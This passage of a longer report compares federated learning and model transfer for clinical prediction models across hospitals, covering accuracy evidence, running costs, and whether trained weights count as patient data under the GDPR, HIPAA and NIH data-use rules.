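Tahir, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning-Based Model for Predicting Mortality*, combined nine studies that compared federated with pooled training. The average AUC was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 0.85) for federated models and 0.82 (0.77 to 0.86) for pooled ones. The review did not cover plain model transfer. It rated four of the nine studies at high risk of bias, and all nine tested their models only on data from the same sources as the training data. None reported whether the predicted risks matched the observed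 death rates.

In some of these studies, the federated model was more accurate than the pooled one. The researchers trained both on the same patients' records, so the difference probably comes from chance or from how they set up the training. It is not evidence that keeping records apart improves a model.

Tests at outside hospitals are more common in heart disease. *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, of which at least seven tested on a site that had supplied no training data. In one of those seven, which detected an inherited thickening of the heart muscle, models trained at a single site had AUCs of 0.79 to 0.82 at outside hospitals, while models trained jointly by several sites had AUCs of 0.90 to 0.96. This is good evidence that a hospital receiving a finished model may do better with a federated one. In a study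 predicting death after heart-valve replacement at 16 Dutch hospitals, the gap was much smaller: 0.65 for local models, 0.67 for federated and 0.68 for pooled. In a study of two Korean emergency departments, the federated model did worse than the local ones, at 0.896 against 0.910. Many of the other studies in the review used public datasets or divided one dataset among simulated hospitals.

*Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer* (Tölle, Garthe and colleagues, 2025) tested both transferred and federated models at real hospitals left out of training, but did not compare them with a model trained on pooled data. Eight German university hospitals held 8,104 heart scans from patients who needed a new valve. One task was to locate points around the valve. With a standard type of neural network, models trained at one hospital had an average error of 3.5 mm at that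 hospital and 4.3 mm elsewhere. Federated training cut these errors to 2.9 and 3.8 mm.

On another task, marking calcium deposits, the same type of network did much worse after federated training than after local training. Its overlap with the experts' outlines, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.71 to 0.50. A second type of network did better with federated training, scoring 0.69 at the outside hospitals against 0.47 for its local versions. The benefit of federated learning can therefore depend on the model as well as the data.

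### Why models lose accuracy at another hospital

A transferred model relies on its inputs meaning the same thing at both hospitals. Suppose hospital B often fails to record creatinine, and its software treats a blank as normal. For an 80-year-old with a recent hospital stay, poor kidney function and no recorded creatinine, hospital A's model then estimates a 20% risk of readmission instead of the 35% it would give with the correct value. As a result, patients with poor kidney function are ranked alongside healthier ones.

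In Florida, the code for the main surgical procedure was missing for 5% of operations in Gainesville's training data but 36% of those in Jacksonville. The Gainesville model relied on that code to predict long stays in intensive care and long periods on a ventilator, and these predictions lost more accuracy in Jacksonville than its others did. The code was missing for 38% to 53% of patients in the groups that the Gainesville model got wrong and the federated model got right.

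Differences between A's and B's patients also affect accuracy. If creatinine is a weaker warning sign at B, A's model ranks B's patients less accurately, and recalibration cannot fix the ranking.

The AUC can also fall with no fault in the model, because some groups of patients are harder to rank. If all of B's patients are about 80, age cannot help to rank them. For wound complications, the Gainesville model scored 0.80 in Gainesville and 0.70 in Jacksonville, but Jacksonville's own model scored only 0.68 on the same Jacksonville patients. A hospital should compare a transferred model with one it could train itself, because the score from the model's home hospital can be misleading.

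### Why differences between hospitals slow federated training

The same differences make federated training slower, because each hospital's local steps pull the shared weights towards the best values for its own patients. Say that hospitals A and B are equally large, and that A's records favour a creatinine weight of 0.80 and B's a weight of 0.25. Suppose also that A's records determine the weight twice as firmly, because more of A's patients have raised creatinine. Pooled training would settle at about

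(2 × 0.80 + 1 × 0.25) / 3 = 0.62

If each hospital instead trains to convergence in every round, the server averages 0.80 and 0.25 and gets 0.53. With fewer local steps per round, the result is closer to 0.62, but the hospitals need more rounds. If their data were alike, they could take many local steps without shifting the result in this way.

Two common variants of federated averaging are designed to limit this effect. FedProx penalises a site for moving far from the shared weights. SCAFFOLD estimates how each site's update direction differs from the average and corrects for the difference, which requires more computation and larger messages. In Florida the three methods performed about equally well. The choice of method matters more when sites differ in what they have labelled. Li and colleagues' cardiovascular review includes a test on heart ultrasound images with incomplete labels, in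 which federated averaging scored 50 out of 100 for overlap with the correct outlines and another federated method scored 80.

Cyclical weight transfer has no averaging step to balance the hospitals' influence on the model. The model adjusts to each hospital's patients in turn and can lose some of what it learned at earlier hospitals. *A comparative study of federated learning methods for COVID-19 detection* describes this difficulty with varied data as the method's main weakness.

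### Running costs

Hospitals need to record a model's inputs in the same way before they can share the model. Clinical experts mapped the three US health systems' data to a common format for intensive care, and Burkhart and colleagues note that automated mapping can be much less accurate. In federated learning, every hospital has to do this work before training starts. In model transfer, the recipient does the matching, as with Delphi-2M and the Danish records. EXAM's developers did not match the data carefully, but they had deliberately chosen inputs that most hospitals record in similar ways, such as vital signs and laboratory values.

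Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues (2025) point out in *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* that hospitals cannot easily have outside contractors label the data if the records must stay on site, so their own doctors will often have to do it.

Federated learning needs computing power at every hospital. According to a review that Hatherley and colleagues cite, most methods required graphics processors where the data are stored, and most hospitals don't have them. A logistic regression runs on an ordinary computer, but a model with 76.9 million weights needs much more computing power. With model transfer, only the first hospital needs the hardware for training.

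Repeated rounds take time and network capacity. For the event model, average AUC rose from 0.767 with one round to 0.779 with five and 0.781 with ten, and 50 rounds brought no further gain. At four bytes per weight, each copy of the model is about 308 megabytes, so sending it in both directions for ten rounds transfers roughly 6 gigabytes per hospital, which most hospital networks could handle.

Waiting is often a bigger problem. Drawing on federated projects in US national laboratories, companies and health research, *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reports that each round can finish only when the least available site has responded, and that long training runs need a way to resume after a failure. One of the studies reviewed by Tahir and colleagues found that federated training took nine times as long as pooled training, and making predictions took 40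 times as long. Predictions need not be that slow elsewhere, since a hospital with its own copy of the finished model can run it like any other model.

Federated learning still requires contracts. Kotevska and colleagues found that in regulated fields, agreements and approvals often take longer than anything else, and that federations fail mostly because people and institutions coordinate poorly. Each site also needs staff who can decide whether it is safe to run someone else's code on patient records. Model transfer needs an agreement too, but the sites do not have to keep their systems synchronized.

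### The "double black box" objection

Complex models are called black boxes because it is hard to see how they reach their outputs. Hatherley and colleagues argue that federated learning adds a second black box, the combined training data, which nobody can inspect. Each hospital sees only its own records, and the developers may see none.

They say this could have several consequences. Developers may not notice that hospitals label the same condition differently, or that the combined data contain very few patients from some group. If the model harms patients because one hospital supplied poor data, it may be impossible to find out which hospital it was. A hospital could benefit from the shared model while contributing little, and an attacker could corrupt the training data at one site with less risk of discovery.

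Hospitals can check their data without sharing it. Tölle and colleagues compared the relative positions of the points that staff had marked on heart scans at each hospital. This exposed unusual labels without revealing anything about individual patients. Staff at every hospital also labelled the same public scans, which showed how much their judgements differed. Simple counts can also reveal problems. To find the problem with procedure codes in Florida, the two hospitals would only have had to exchange two percentages.

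Hatherley and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that studies of federated learning cannot provide any information about the training data. But such a check finds only problems that someone thought to look for, whereas an analyst with all the records may come across others by accident. Even with a common format, two hospitals can record different things in the same field.

Another reply is that testing reveals a bad model even if nobody knows why it is bad. The German hospitals could tell that federated training had ruined one network's marking of calcium deposits. They could also retrain the model without one hospital's data to see whether it improved, though repeating this for each of many hospitals would take many training runs. Testing helps much less with rare diseases and small groups of patients, because there may be no single hospital with enough of these patients to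 measure the model's accuracy.

The server can also look for unusual updates, but these may come from faulty data or from a hospital with unusual patients. Including such patients is one of the main reasons to use federated learning, and a server that discards these updates could make the model worse for them.

Hatherley and colleagues also argue that federated learning rules out explaining a prediction by pointing to the training patients who influenced it, because federated learning is meant to prevent inferences about the training data. But ordinary federated learning doesn't guarantee that such inferences are impossible. Each hospital has the model's weights and its own records, so in principle it can calculate how strongly its own patients affected a prediction. However, nobody can look through the most influential patients from all the hospitals together.

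The objection is strongest when pooling is a real alternative, and even then only people with access to the pooled records can inspect them. Model transfer has much the same problem as federated learning, since hospital B cannot examine the records used to train hospital A's model. But A can examine all of them, so B can at least ask A about them.

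## Whether a trained model counts as patient data in law

Hospitals and software suppliers often defend model transfer and federated learning with a short argument:

1. The patient records stay at the hospital.
2. Only weights leave.
3. Weights are not patient data.
4. Therefore the hospital does not disclose any patient data.

The first two premises are usually true, although a nearest-neighbour model contains its training records. The third is harder to judge because it depends on what someone can learn from the weights and how the law defines patient data. If a weights file is patient data, hospital A needs a legal basis for sending it to hospital B, and B needs one for keeping it. If it is not, privacy law doesn't prevent them from sharing the file, but A's contracts might.

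### Personal data under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers personal data, which it defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Health data get extra protection: nobody may process them unless a listed exception applies, such as the provision of health care.

People can sometimes be identified from records even after their names are removed. If A's records include a 104-year-old with heart failure, many local people may know who that is. Under the GDPR, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, by the organisation that controls the data or by another person, taking into account cost, time and available technology. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a means does not count if the law prohibits it, or if it would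 take so much effort that the risk of identification is insignificant.

Under this test, the four weights of hospital A's readmission model are very unlikely to be personal data, because each one reflects 10,000 patients. Someone with the exact weights and 9,999 of the records could perhaps work out the last record, but nobody outside the hospital is likely to have those records. The answer is much less clear for a model with 76.9 million weights, like the event model trained at three US health systems.

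### The EDPB's opinion on trained models

In September 2024, Ireland's data-protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data-protection authorities, whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the legal definition of personal data. The EDPB answered that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion is addressed to the national authorities and is not a court ruling, but they are supposed to take the utmost account of it.

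The EDPB concluded that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous", and that authorities must assess them case by case. Some models are never anonymous because their purpose is to provide information about people in the training data, such as a model trained to imitate a particular person's voice. In other models, personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights, even if nobody intended it and only a machine can read them. The third premise is therefore not true of models in general, but the EDPB did not adopt a rule that every model trained on patients' data is patient data.

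For a model to be anonymous, two likelihoods must both be insignificant:

- the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the training patients directly from the model, including by statistical inference
- the likelihood that someone could obtain such data from the model's answers to queries, whether on purpose or by accident

Keeping the weights on A's server helps with the first but not the second. The EDPB also expects A to consider what would happen if the weights leaked.

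Both likelihoods must be insignificant "for any data subject". Suppose a hospital trains a model that reveals nothing about 9,999 of its patients but lets someone else work out the diagnosis of one patient with a very rare disease. The average risk is tiny, but the model is not anonymous. An average result from privacy tests is therefore not enough to show that a model is anonymous.

To judge these likelihoods, the EDPB lists factors including how unusual the training records are, how the developer trained the model, who will have access to it and what else those people know. Authorities may accept less testing for a model that only employees can use than for a public one, which an unknown number of people can attack with unknown methods. A model that A sends only to B falls between the two. A knows who will receive it and can set conditions, but B's staff understand heart-failure records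 and may have treated some of the same patients.

The assessment also takes account of new technology, so the answer can change. If someone finds a better attack in two years, A can update a model on its own server, but it cannot be sure of getting back every copy of a file it has sent out.

#### Tests and paperwork

The EDPB suggests testing a model against several kinds of attack. *Membership inference* uses the model to work out whether a particular person's record was in its training data, and *attribute inference* uses it to work out an unknown fact about a person. *Model inversion* and *reconstruction* try to recover the training data. *Regurgitation* is when a model repeats its training data in its output, and *exfiltration* is getting data out of the model. Passing these tests is evidence only that the model resists the attacks the hospital tried.

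Hospital A would also need records of what it did. The EDPB mentions advice from the hospital's data protection officer, the measures A took to reduce the risk, and reports on who tested the model, when and how. It also mentions the ratio of training data to weights. The readmission model has 2,500 patients for each weight, while Delphi-2M has more weights than people in its training data. No ratio settles the matter by itself, and the EDPB says its list is neither complete nor compulsory. But if an authority cannot confirm from the records that A took effective measures, it may find that A broke the GDPR's accountability rule, which requires organisations to be able to show that they comply.

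The EDPB does not say in its opinion how high an attack's success rate can be and still count as insignificant, or how many weeks of expert work an attack must take before it counts as unreasonable. It also left out the GDPR's special rules on health data. A hospital can therefore use the opinion to judge whether its model contains personal data, but not to find out which exception would allow it to share a model that does.

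#### What the recipient has to check

If A's model contains personal data, B becomes responsible for those data when it starts using the model. The EDPB expects B to make an appropriate check that A did not train the model unlawfully. B should consider where the training data came from, whether they came from a data breach, and whether an authority or court has found that the training broke the law. The check should be more thorough when using the model poses a greater risk to the patients whose data were used to train it.

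Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must declare that the system complies with data-protection law. Authorities may take this declaration into account, but the EDPB does not treat it as conclusive, so B cannot rely on it alone.

Hospital B also has a practical reason to check whether A trained the model lawfully. If it didn't, an authority can fine A, order it to erase some or all of the training data or, where proportionate, order it to erase the model. A may also have to notify B, which could lose a model its staff use every day even though it did nothing wrong.

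If, however, A trained the model unlawfully but the finished model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running the model, and A's earlier breach does not make B's use of it unlawful. B must still follow the GDPR when it enters its own patients' details. The EDPB says that A's mere assertion that the model is anonymous is not enough.

### The Swedish readmission case

A Swedish regulator had already applied the law to a model much like the one shared by hospitals A and B. Region Halland, which runs public health care in one part of Sweden, and Sahlgrenska University Hospital wanted to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They chose federated learning to avoid giving each other patient data. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, supported the project.

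In autumn 2022 the project was the first to enter a regulatory sandbox at IMY, the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection. In a sandbox, a regulator advises on a new project before it goes ahead. IMY published its advice in *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* ("Federated machine learning between two care providers", 2023).

The two providers agreed on a model and a set of variables, such as sex, age and length of stay. A central server would combine their models' weights after each round of local training. The providers tested this set-up without real patient data, so IMY was judging what would happen if they used such data.

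#### Three questions

IMY and the participants chose three legal questions.

IMY thought that each care provider could probably train the model on its own patients' data. Sweden's Patient Data Act allows providers to use patient data to develop and secure the quality of their work. The duty to do so comes from a separate health-care law, and the official papers behind that duty, which date from the mid-1990s, do not cover the development of AI tools. IMY consulted the National Board of Health and Welfare, which favoured a technology-neutral reading of the health-care law, and IMY agreed.

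IMY concluded that the providers would disclose personal data to each other, because the local weights might retain details of the training patients and the combined model would carry those details to the other provider. Each provider would hold both the combined model and its own training data, which is what the attacks described to IMY require. The providers estimated that an attack would take expert knowledge, intent and a couple of weeks' work, and that it might succeed in some cases. IMY's English summary describes obtaining the other side's data as "possible, albeit cumbersome".

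IMY did not find a legal basis for that disclosure. Both providers are public authorities, and Swedish authorities must generally give each other information on request unless it is secret, which patient data usually are. IMY did not examine whether any exception to secrecy applied, or whether either provider had a legal basis for using the other's patient data.

The providers therefore had probable approval for the local training but no confirmed legal basis for exchanging the weights, which federated learning requires.

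#### How strong was the evidence?

IMY based its answer to the second question on two kinds of attack, neither of which was carried out on real patients. The first was membership inference. In IMY's example, one provider finds out that a 67-year-old woman with blood group AB was probably in the training data. Everyone in those data had heart failure, so this reveals her diagnosis. Because there are only two providers, the one making the attack can also rule out its own patients and conclude that the other provider treated her.

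The second attack, model inversion, starts with a random made-up patient and keeps changing the details until the predicted risk approaches 100%. IMY describes the resulting details as probably belonging to someone in the training data, but this is a weak inference because a model can give a high risk for a patient who never existed. In the four-weight model, even a patient with raised creatinine and a recent hospital stay would need to be over 430 years old to reach a risk of 95%. A more complicated model may contain more information about individuals, but a high predicted risk alone does not show that it does.

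The membership attack therefore better supports IMY's conclusion, but IMY did not measure how often it would work. IMY found that disclosure could not be ruled out, whereas the EDPB later asked whether the likelihood of disclosure was insignificant. The same project might pass the EDPB's test if thorough attacks on the real model failed.

IMY also did not discuss whether a provider that recovered the entry "woman, 67, three days in hospital" could tell who she was. IMY may have thought this unnecessary because the provider that treated her could certainly identify her. But the EU courts were then considering a case about whether that is enough to make the information personal data for everyone else.

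#### Limits and later work

IMY said its conclusion does not necessarily apply to other forms of federated learning. It had not settled who was legally responsible for the central server, how the providers should inform patients, or whether they planned to use more data than necessary. It suggested ways to reduce the risk but did not test them. The providers could use a simpler model or train it less, to make it less likely to fit individual patients too closely. They could also add random noise through differential privacy, a method that limits how much one person's data can affect what is released.

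IMY planned a second sandbox project for 2023. AI Sweden and its partners, including both care providers, later developed LeakPro, a tool for testing how much information models leak.

### Data that are personal for one holder but not another

In *EDPS v SRB*, the EU courts considered whether the same information can be personal data for one organisation and not for another. The case concerned a bank, but the question also matters for hospitals.

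In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, took charge of winding up Banco Popular in Spain. It invited shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. The SRB then sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte with a code in place of each commenter's name, and only the SRB could match the codes to the names. Such data are *pseudonymised*. Several commenters complained that the SRB had not told them that Deloitte would receive their data, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) agreed with them. The SRB challenged the decision and won in the General Court in 2023.

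The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in September 2025 and sent the case back. It held that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people concerned. But the SRB's duty to inform people about who would receive their data depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected the data. It could, so it had to tell them that Deloitte would receive the data, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

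The Court also said that when data are passed on, the people in them count as identifiable if the sender cannot rule out that the recipient has reasonable means of identifying them, such as cross-checking with other data. This applies both to the transfer and to what the recipient does with the data afterwards.

#### What this means for a transferred model

A model differs somewhat from Deloitte's file because there is no list of codes that A could withhold. If the model has retained something about a patient, B identifies that patient by combining the model with what B already knows. Whether B can identify patients therefore depends more on B's other data than on whether A has withheld the names.

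Suppose A's large model has retained details of a few unusual patients. The table shows how a test that depends on who holds the model file might apply to different holders of the same file. These examples are hypothetical because the Court has not ruled on a trained model.

| Who holds the model | How they might identify a patient | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | Compare the details with its original records | Personal data |
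| Hospital B, in the next town | Compare them with its own records of shared patients | Probably personal data |
| Hospital C, in another country, with no shared patients | Search public information | Possibly not personal data |
| Anyone, after A publishes the file | Use any records that anyone holds | Probably personal data |

The test could make it easier for C to use the model, because C might have no GDPR duties towards A's patients. It helps A much less, because A would still have to work out what C knows before sending the file, and might have to tell its patients about C even if C could not identify any of them. If C later sent the model to B, that transfer could involve personal data even though C had never been able to identify anyone.

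The Swedish providers' situation was close to the one in the second row of the table. They treat patients in neighbouring areas, so both have probably treated some of the same people with heart failure. Under the ruling, they can now argue that recovered details are not personal data unless the other provider can tell whose they are, but that argument would be difficult to win.

The ruling is also in some tension with the EDPB's earlier opinion, which covers the means available to "another person" in general, including people who were never meant to receive the model. If C's copy might leak, an authority could reasonably ask what B or a stranger could do with it. Neither document specifies how likely a leak must be before C has to consider it.

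### The Digital Omnibus dispute

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a version of the recipient-based test to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several EU laws on data and technology. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) sets out the Commission's wording alongside the changes sought by the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

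Under the Commission's wording, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. It would not become personal data for that organisation "merely because a potential subsequent recipient" could identify the person, which seems to go further than the Court did. If C, which cannot identify A's patients, sent the model to B, which can, C could argue that it had never handled personal data.

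Data-protection authorities opposed the change. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the head of the EDPS, said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Several governments also had doubts and saw the new definition as a "substantial change" to the GDPR (Agence Europe, *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR*). The Council removed the definition in its February 2026 draft. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

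The dispute then moved to the guidance that would accompany the law. The June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would require the EDPB to issue an opinion on both pseudonymisation and anonymisation. The opinion would explain when pseudonymisation can stop anyone but the original organisation from identifying people, and what makes data anonymous. The organisation would still have to show that its own data meet the standard. This could eventually give hospitals some of the detail that the 2024 opinion lacks.

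The June draft also includes a new exception for developers who tried to keep sensitive data out of training but did not fully succeed. If removing the data from the model were impossible or took clearly disproportionate effort, the developer could leave them there but would have to protect them from disclosure. Hospital A could not use this exception for its readmission model, because it uses health data on purpose. But the draft refers to sensitive data "memorised in the AI system or AI model", so the governments negotiating the law evidently do not assume that weights can never contain personal data.

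The Council of the EU announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). It keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds rules on pseudonymisation, as White reports. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and the European Parliament is due to settle its own position in February 2027. The two must then negotiate a final text. Until it becomes law, hospitals must apply the current definition as the Court interpreted it in *EDPS v SRB*.

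The Council's position would also let companies train AI on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest", though people could object. This would help hospitals A and B little, because public authorities generally cannot rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks, and any hospital would still need one of the exceptions for health data.

### HIPAA and a weights file

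US law uses a different definition. The privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) cover *protected health information*, which is information about a person's health, care or payment for care that identifies the person or gives a reasonable basis to believe someone could use it to identify them. HIPAA applies to most health-care providers, to health insurers and to the contractors that handle patient data for them.

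Information that does not meet this definition falls outside the rules. HIPAA gives hospitals two ways to show that information is *de-identified*, and therefore no longer protected. If A's weights file did count as protected health information, A would need the patients' permission to share it, or another route HIPAA allows, such as a research waiver or a limited dataset shared under a data-use agreement.

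#### Safe Harbor

Under *Safe Harbor*, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers, full-face photographs, most dates and most geographical details smaller than a state. It must put all ages above 89 into a single group. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify a patient.

The four-weight readmission model passes easily because it contains no names or dates, and nobody could reasonably expect to identify a patient from its four weights.

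A large model may contain no readable names either, but that proves less. If a language model is trained on discharge letters, a search of its file would not find a patient's name because the file consists of numbers, but the model might still produce the name in reply to a query. A hospital could argue that the file contains none of the 18 identifiers, and a patient could answer that the hospital never removed the name and only stored it in another form. The list of identifiers was written for records with fields and text that someone can inspect, so it is a poor guide to who is right.

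Hospital A can avoid much of this problem by applying Safe Harbor to the records before training. For the readmission model, it would group all patients aged 90 or over and remove the exact dates of hospital stays. It could keep the yes-or-no entry for a hospital stay in the past six months. It is much easier to argue that a model contains no protected health information if it was trained only on properly de-identified records, because its training data never included the 18 identifiers. Doctors' notes are harder to de-identify because software can easily miss a name.

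Safe Harbor's requirement that A have no actual knowledge that the information could identify a patient is also fairly easy to meet. The US Department of Health and Human Services said in 2012 guidance that a hospital does not have actual knowledge just because it knows of research on re-identifying people. Published attacks on other models would therefore probably not disqualify A's model. But if A attacked its own model and recovered a patient's identity, it would have actual knowledge. A hospital that relies on Safe Harbor therefore has a legal reason not to test its model. Under the EDPB's approach, a European hospital has a reason to test, because it will struggle to show that an untested model is anonymous.

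#### Expert Determination

The second route, *Expert Determination*, fits a trained model better. A person with suitable statistical knowledge must find that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient, using the information alone or with other reasonably available information. The expert must also document how they reached that conclusion.

An expert could attack A's model in the same ways that B might, then decide whether the remaining risk was small enough. The expert could also consider the patients A and B have in common and any contract that forbids B to identify people. US law has therefore long used a test that depends on the recipient, an approach the EU is still debating. The drawback is also similar, since a finding that covers B does not necessarily cover a company to which B later passes the file.

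The 2012 guidance sets no number for a "very small" risk and requires no particular qualification for the expert. Two experts could both follow the guidance and reach different conclusions about the same model.

#### What the US guidance leaves open

The 2012 guidance is about datasets and does not explain how to apply either route to a model's weights. It is unclear whether the weights are even information about any individual's health. A hospital could argue that they describe patterns across thousands of patients. That argument is convincing for a model with four weights, but much less so for one that can repeat part of a patient's record.

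It is also unclear whether membership inference counts as identifying someone. Suppose B already has a patient's name, age and blood results, and uses A's model to find out that the patient was treated for heart failure at A. B has learned something private, but it already knew who the patient was. HIPAA's definition concerns using information to identify a person, so an expert who read it narrowly might ignore this attack. IMY treated the same kind of discovery as a disclosure of personal data.

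Federated learning makes the expert's job harder still, because each hospital sends the server an update in every training round. An expert who examines only the final model has not assessed what those updates could reveal to whoever runs the server, either individually or when compared from one round to the next.

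## Data-use conditions that apply to the trained model

Even if a trained model is not legally patient data, the contract under which someone obtained the training records may restrict what they can do with the model. A *data-use agreement* states who may use a dataset, for what purpose, and what they may keep or pass on. Some agreements extend these conditions to anything computed from the dataset, including a model's weights. The data's owner can then object to a model's release without showing that it could be used to identify a patient.

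### Limited data sets under HIPAA

HIPAA allows a hospital to share a *limited data set* for research, public health or health-care operations without asking the patients. The hospital must remove names, street addresses, record numbers and other direct identifiers, but it can keep full dates and five-digit postal codes, which Safe Harbor generally does not allow. A limited data set is still protected health information, so the recipient must sign a data-use agreement before receiving it.

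The agreement must set out the permitted uses and who may use or receive the data. The recipient must also promise to:

- use and disclose the data only as the agreement or the law allows
- protect the data with appropriate safeguards
- report any use or disclosure that breaks the agreement
- hold its agents to the same conditions
- not identify the patients or contact them

None of these terms mentions trained models, and HIPAA does not require the recipient of a limited data set to destroy it when the project ends. Suppose hospital A gives a university a limited data set for research on readmission, and the university licenses the resulting model to a software company. The hospital might argue that the weights are its data in another form, while the university might call them a research result. They could avoid such a dispute by agreeing beforehand whether a model counts as derived data,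 who may hold its weights or query it, and what happens to it when the project ends.

Research consortia have written many such contracts. In *Toward ethical provenance tracking*, Bernier, Knoppers and colleagues (2025) compared 29 of them to identify the most common types of clause. The comparison was part of work on a model agreement for the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health.

All these contracts are hard to enforce. According to *Biomedical data repositories require governance for artificial intelligence/machine learning applications*, repositories often lack the staff and legal tools to monitor users, and HIPAA gives patients no right to sue over a privacy breach. The paper also describes temporary suspension of a user's access as a doubtful deterrent. Suspension would be even less effective against someone who already has the trained model and no longer needs the data.

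### The NIH rule on generative models

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has written conditions specifically for models. It oversees repositories of genomic and related health data from research participants. Much of this data is *controlled-access*, meaning researchers can use it only after a committee approves their project. For genomic data, approval lasts a year and is renewable.

The researcher's institution signs an agreement with NIH that covers both the data and any *data derivatives*, which are data derived from the controlled-access datasets, such as a dataset in which software has filled in unmeasured genetic variants. NIH can also designate other things as derivatives. Users may not sell derivatives, or give them to anyone outside the approved request without NIH's written permission. They must destroy them when the project closes.

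On 28 March 2025, NIH applied this definition to generative models, which produce new data resembling their training data, such as text or genetic sequences. Under NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), a generative model trained on controlled-access data is a data derivative, and so are its weights. Researchers may still train such models if NIH has approved that use, but with two restrictions:

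- They may share the model only with collaborators who are also approved users.
- They may not keep the model after the project closes, though they can apply to renew the project and go on using it.

A collaborator at another institution has to apply separately, with the same project title and research statement. NIH also forbids researchers from entering controlled-access data into public AI tools.

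The rule applies whether or not anyone has recovered a participant's data from the model. The rule also affects federated learning, which NIH does not mention in the notice. If two universities trained a generative model together on controlled-access data, every update containing model weights would apparently be a derivative. Both universities would need approval, and so would anyone who ran the server and could read the updates.

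#### From a temporary pause to a draft policy

Two months later, NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) described the restrictions as a temporary pause. NIH was concerned that generative models may memorise their training data and leak those data once researchers share or keep the models. It asked how serious this risk was, which privacy techniques could reduce it and what else might help. Comments closed on 16 July 2025, and NIH said it intended to issue guidance on how researchers could share and keep these models.

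The next large proposal, a draft policy that NIH (2025) published on 18 December, sets no conditions for releasing a trained model. It lists the types of data that NIH-supported researchers would have to keep under controlled access, including genomic data, personal health data and images of the face or head. Researchers could share such data openly only with participants' explicit consent and after an institutional review, or where federal law or an international agreement allowed it.

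The NIH draft discusses a service similar to query-only access to a model. An *imputation server* holds a reference collection of genomes. A researcher uploads incomplete genetic data, and the server predicts the missing variants without showing the researcher the collection. NIH currently allows this with its controlled-access data only in limited circumstances. In the draft, NIH asks whether approved users should be able to run such servers if they protect them against attack, meet NIH's security standards, and have a federal agency fund or operate the server. NIH is therefore prepared to consider query-only access to something built from controlled data, but under strict conditions.

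Comments on the draft closed on 18 March 2026. In NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026), the American Society of Human Genetics asked for rules on when AI systems may "access, process, or learn from" controlled-access data and for more guidance on federated data networks. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) urged NIH to support reproducible AI development inside controlled-access environments.

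In April 2026, NIH's *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* extended a similar ban to developers who build and test software for any NIH controlled-access repository. They may not pass on derivatives and must destroy them when their work ends. But the notice does not mention generative models or lift the pause, which still appeared to be in force in December 2026, 20 months after it began.

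#### Which models the rule leaves out

The March 2025 notice covers generative models trained on NIH's controlled-access genomic data and the accompanying health data. It does not apply to a model that a hospital trains only on its own records. Delphi-2M and the event model trained at three US health systems are both generative, but their developers used other data.

The notice also does not cover models that only predict or classify, such as a logistic regression or a random forest. They may still be restricted, because NIH's general definition of a derivative, "data derived from controlled-access datasets", could be read to include any set of weights. But NIH also encourages researchers to publish their findings, which ordinarily include tables of regression coefficients. The December draft classes estimates of how strongly each genetic variant affects a disease as *genomic summary results*,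 and NIH may issue guidance that such results typically need no access controls. A simple risk score built from these estimates is therefore much easier to publish than a generative model.

The boundary between generative and non-generative models does not match the privacy risk very well. A nearest-neighbour model is not generative, but its file contains the training records. A small generative model trained on a very large dataset might retain nothing about any individual. NIH could treat the nearest-neighbour file as a copy of the data, but it would be harder to decide how to treat a large classifier that has memorised some participants' data.

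Rules on derivatives also differ between repositories. NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025) gives standard terms for all the agency's controlled-access repositories, including those without genomic data. The terms forbid users to pass on the data and require them to destroy all copies at the end, but do not mention derivatives. A researcher using one of these repositories needs to check whether its agreement adds any terms about models.

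#### Arguments for and against the rule

One argument for the rule is that a mistake would be permanent. Participants cannot change their genomes, which also reveal information about their relatives. *Transformer models in genomics* warns that genomic models may memorise the patterns of variants that individuals inherited, and that an attacker could recover fragments of the training data. If a new attack emerged after researchers had published the weights, NIH could do nothing about it.

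The rule also applies the limits of participants' consent to the model. Some participants agree only to certain kinds of research, and approved users must respect those limits, but an outsider who downloads the model's weights has not agreed to do so. Repositories struggle to police even approved users, so there is a reasonable case for limiting how many people have the file.

The main argument against the rule is that it treats all generative models alike. A researcher who limits memorisation during training and tests the model thoroughly faces the same restrictions as one who does neither. The notice sets no level of risk below which a model may be released, so researchers have little incentive to make their models safer.

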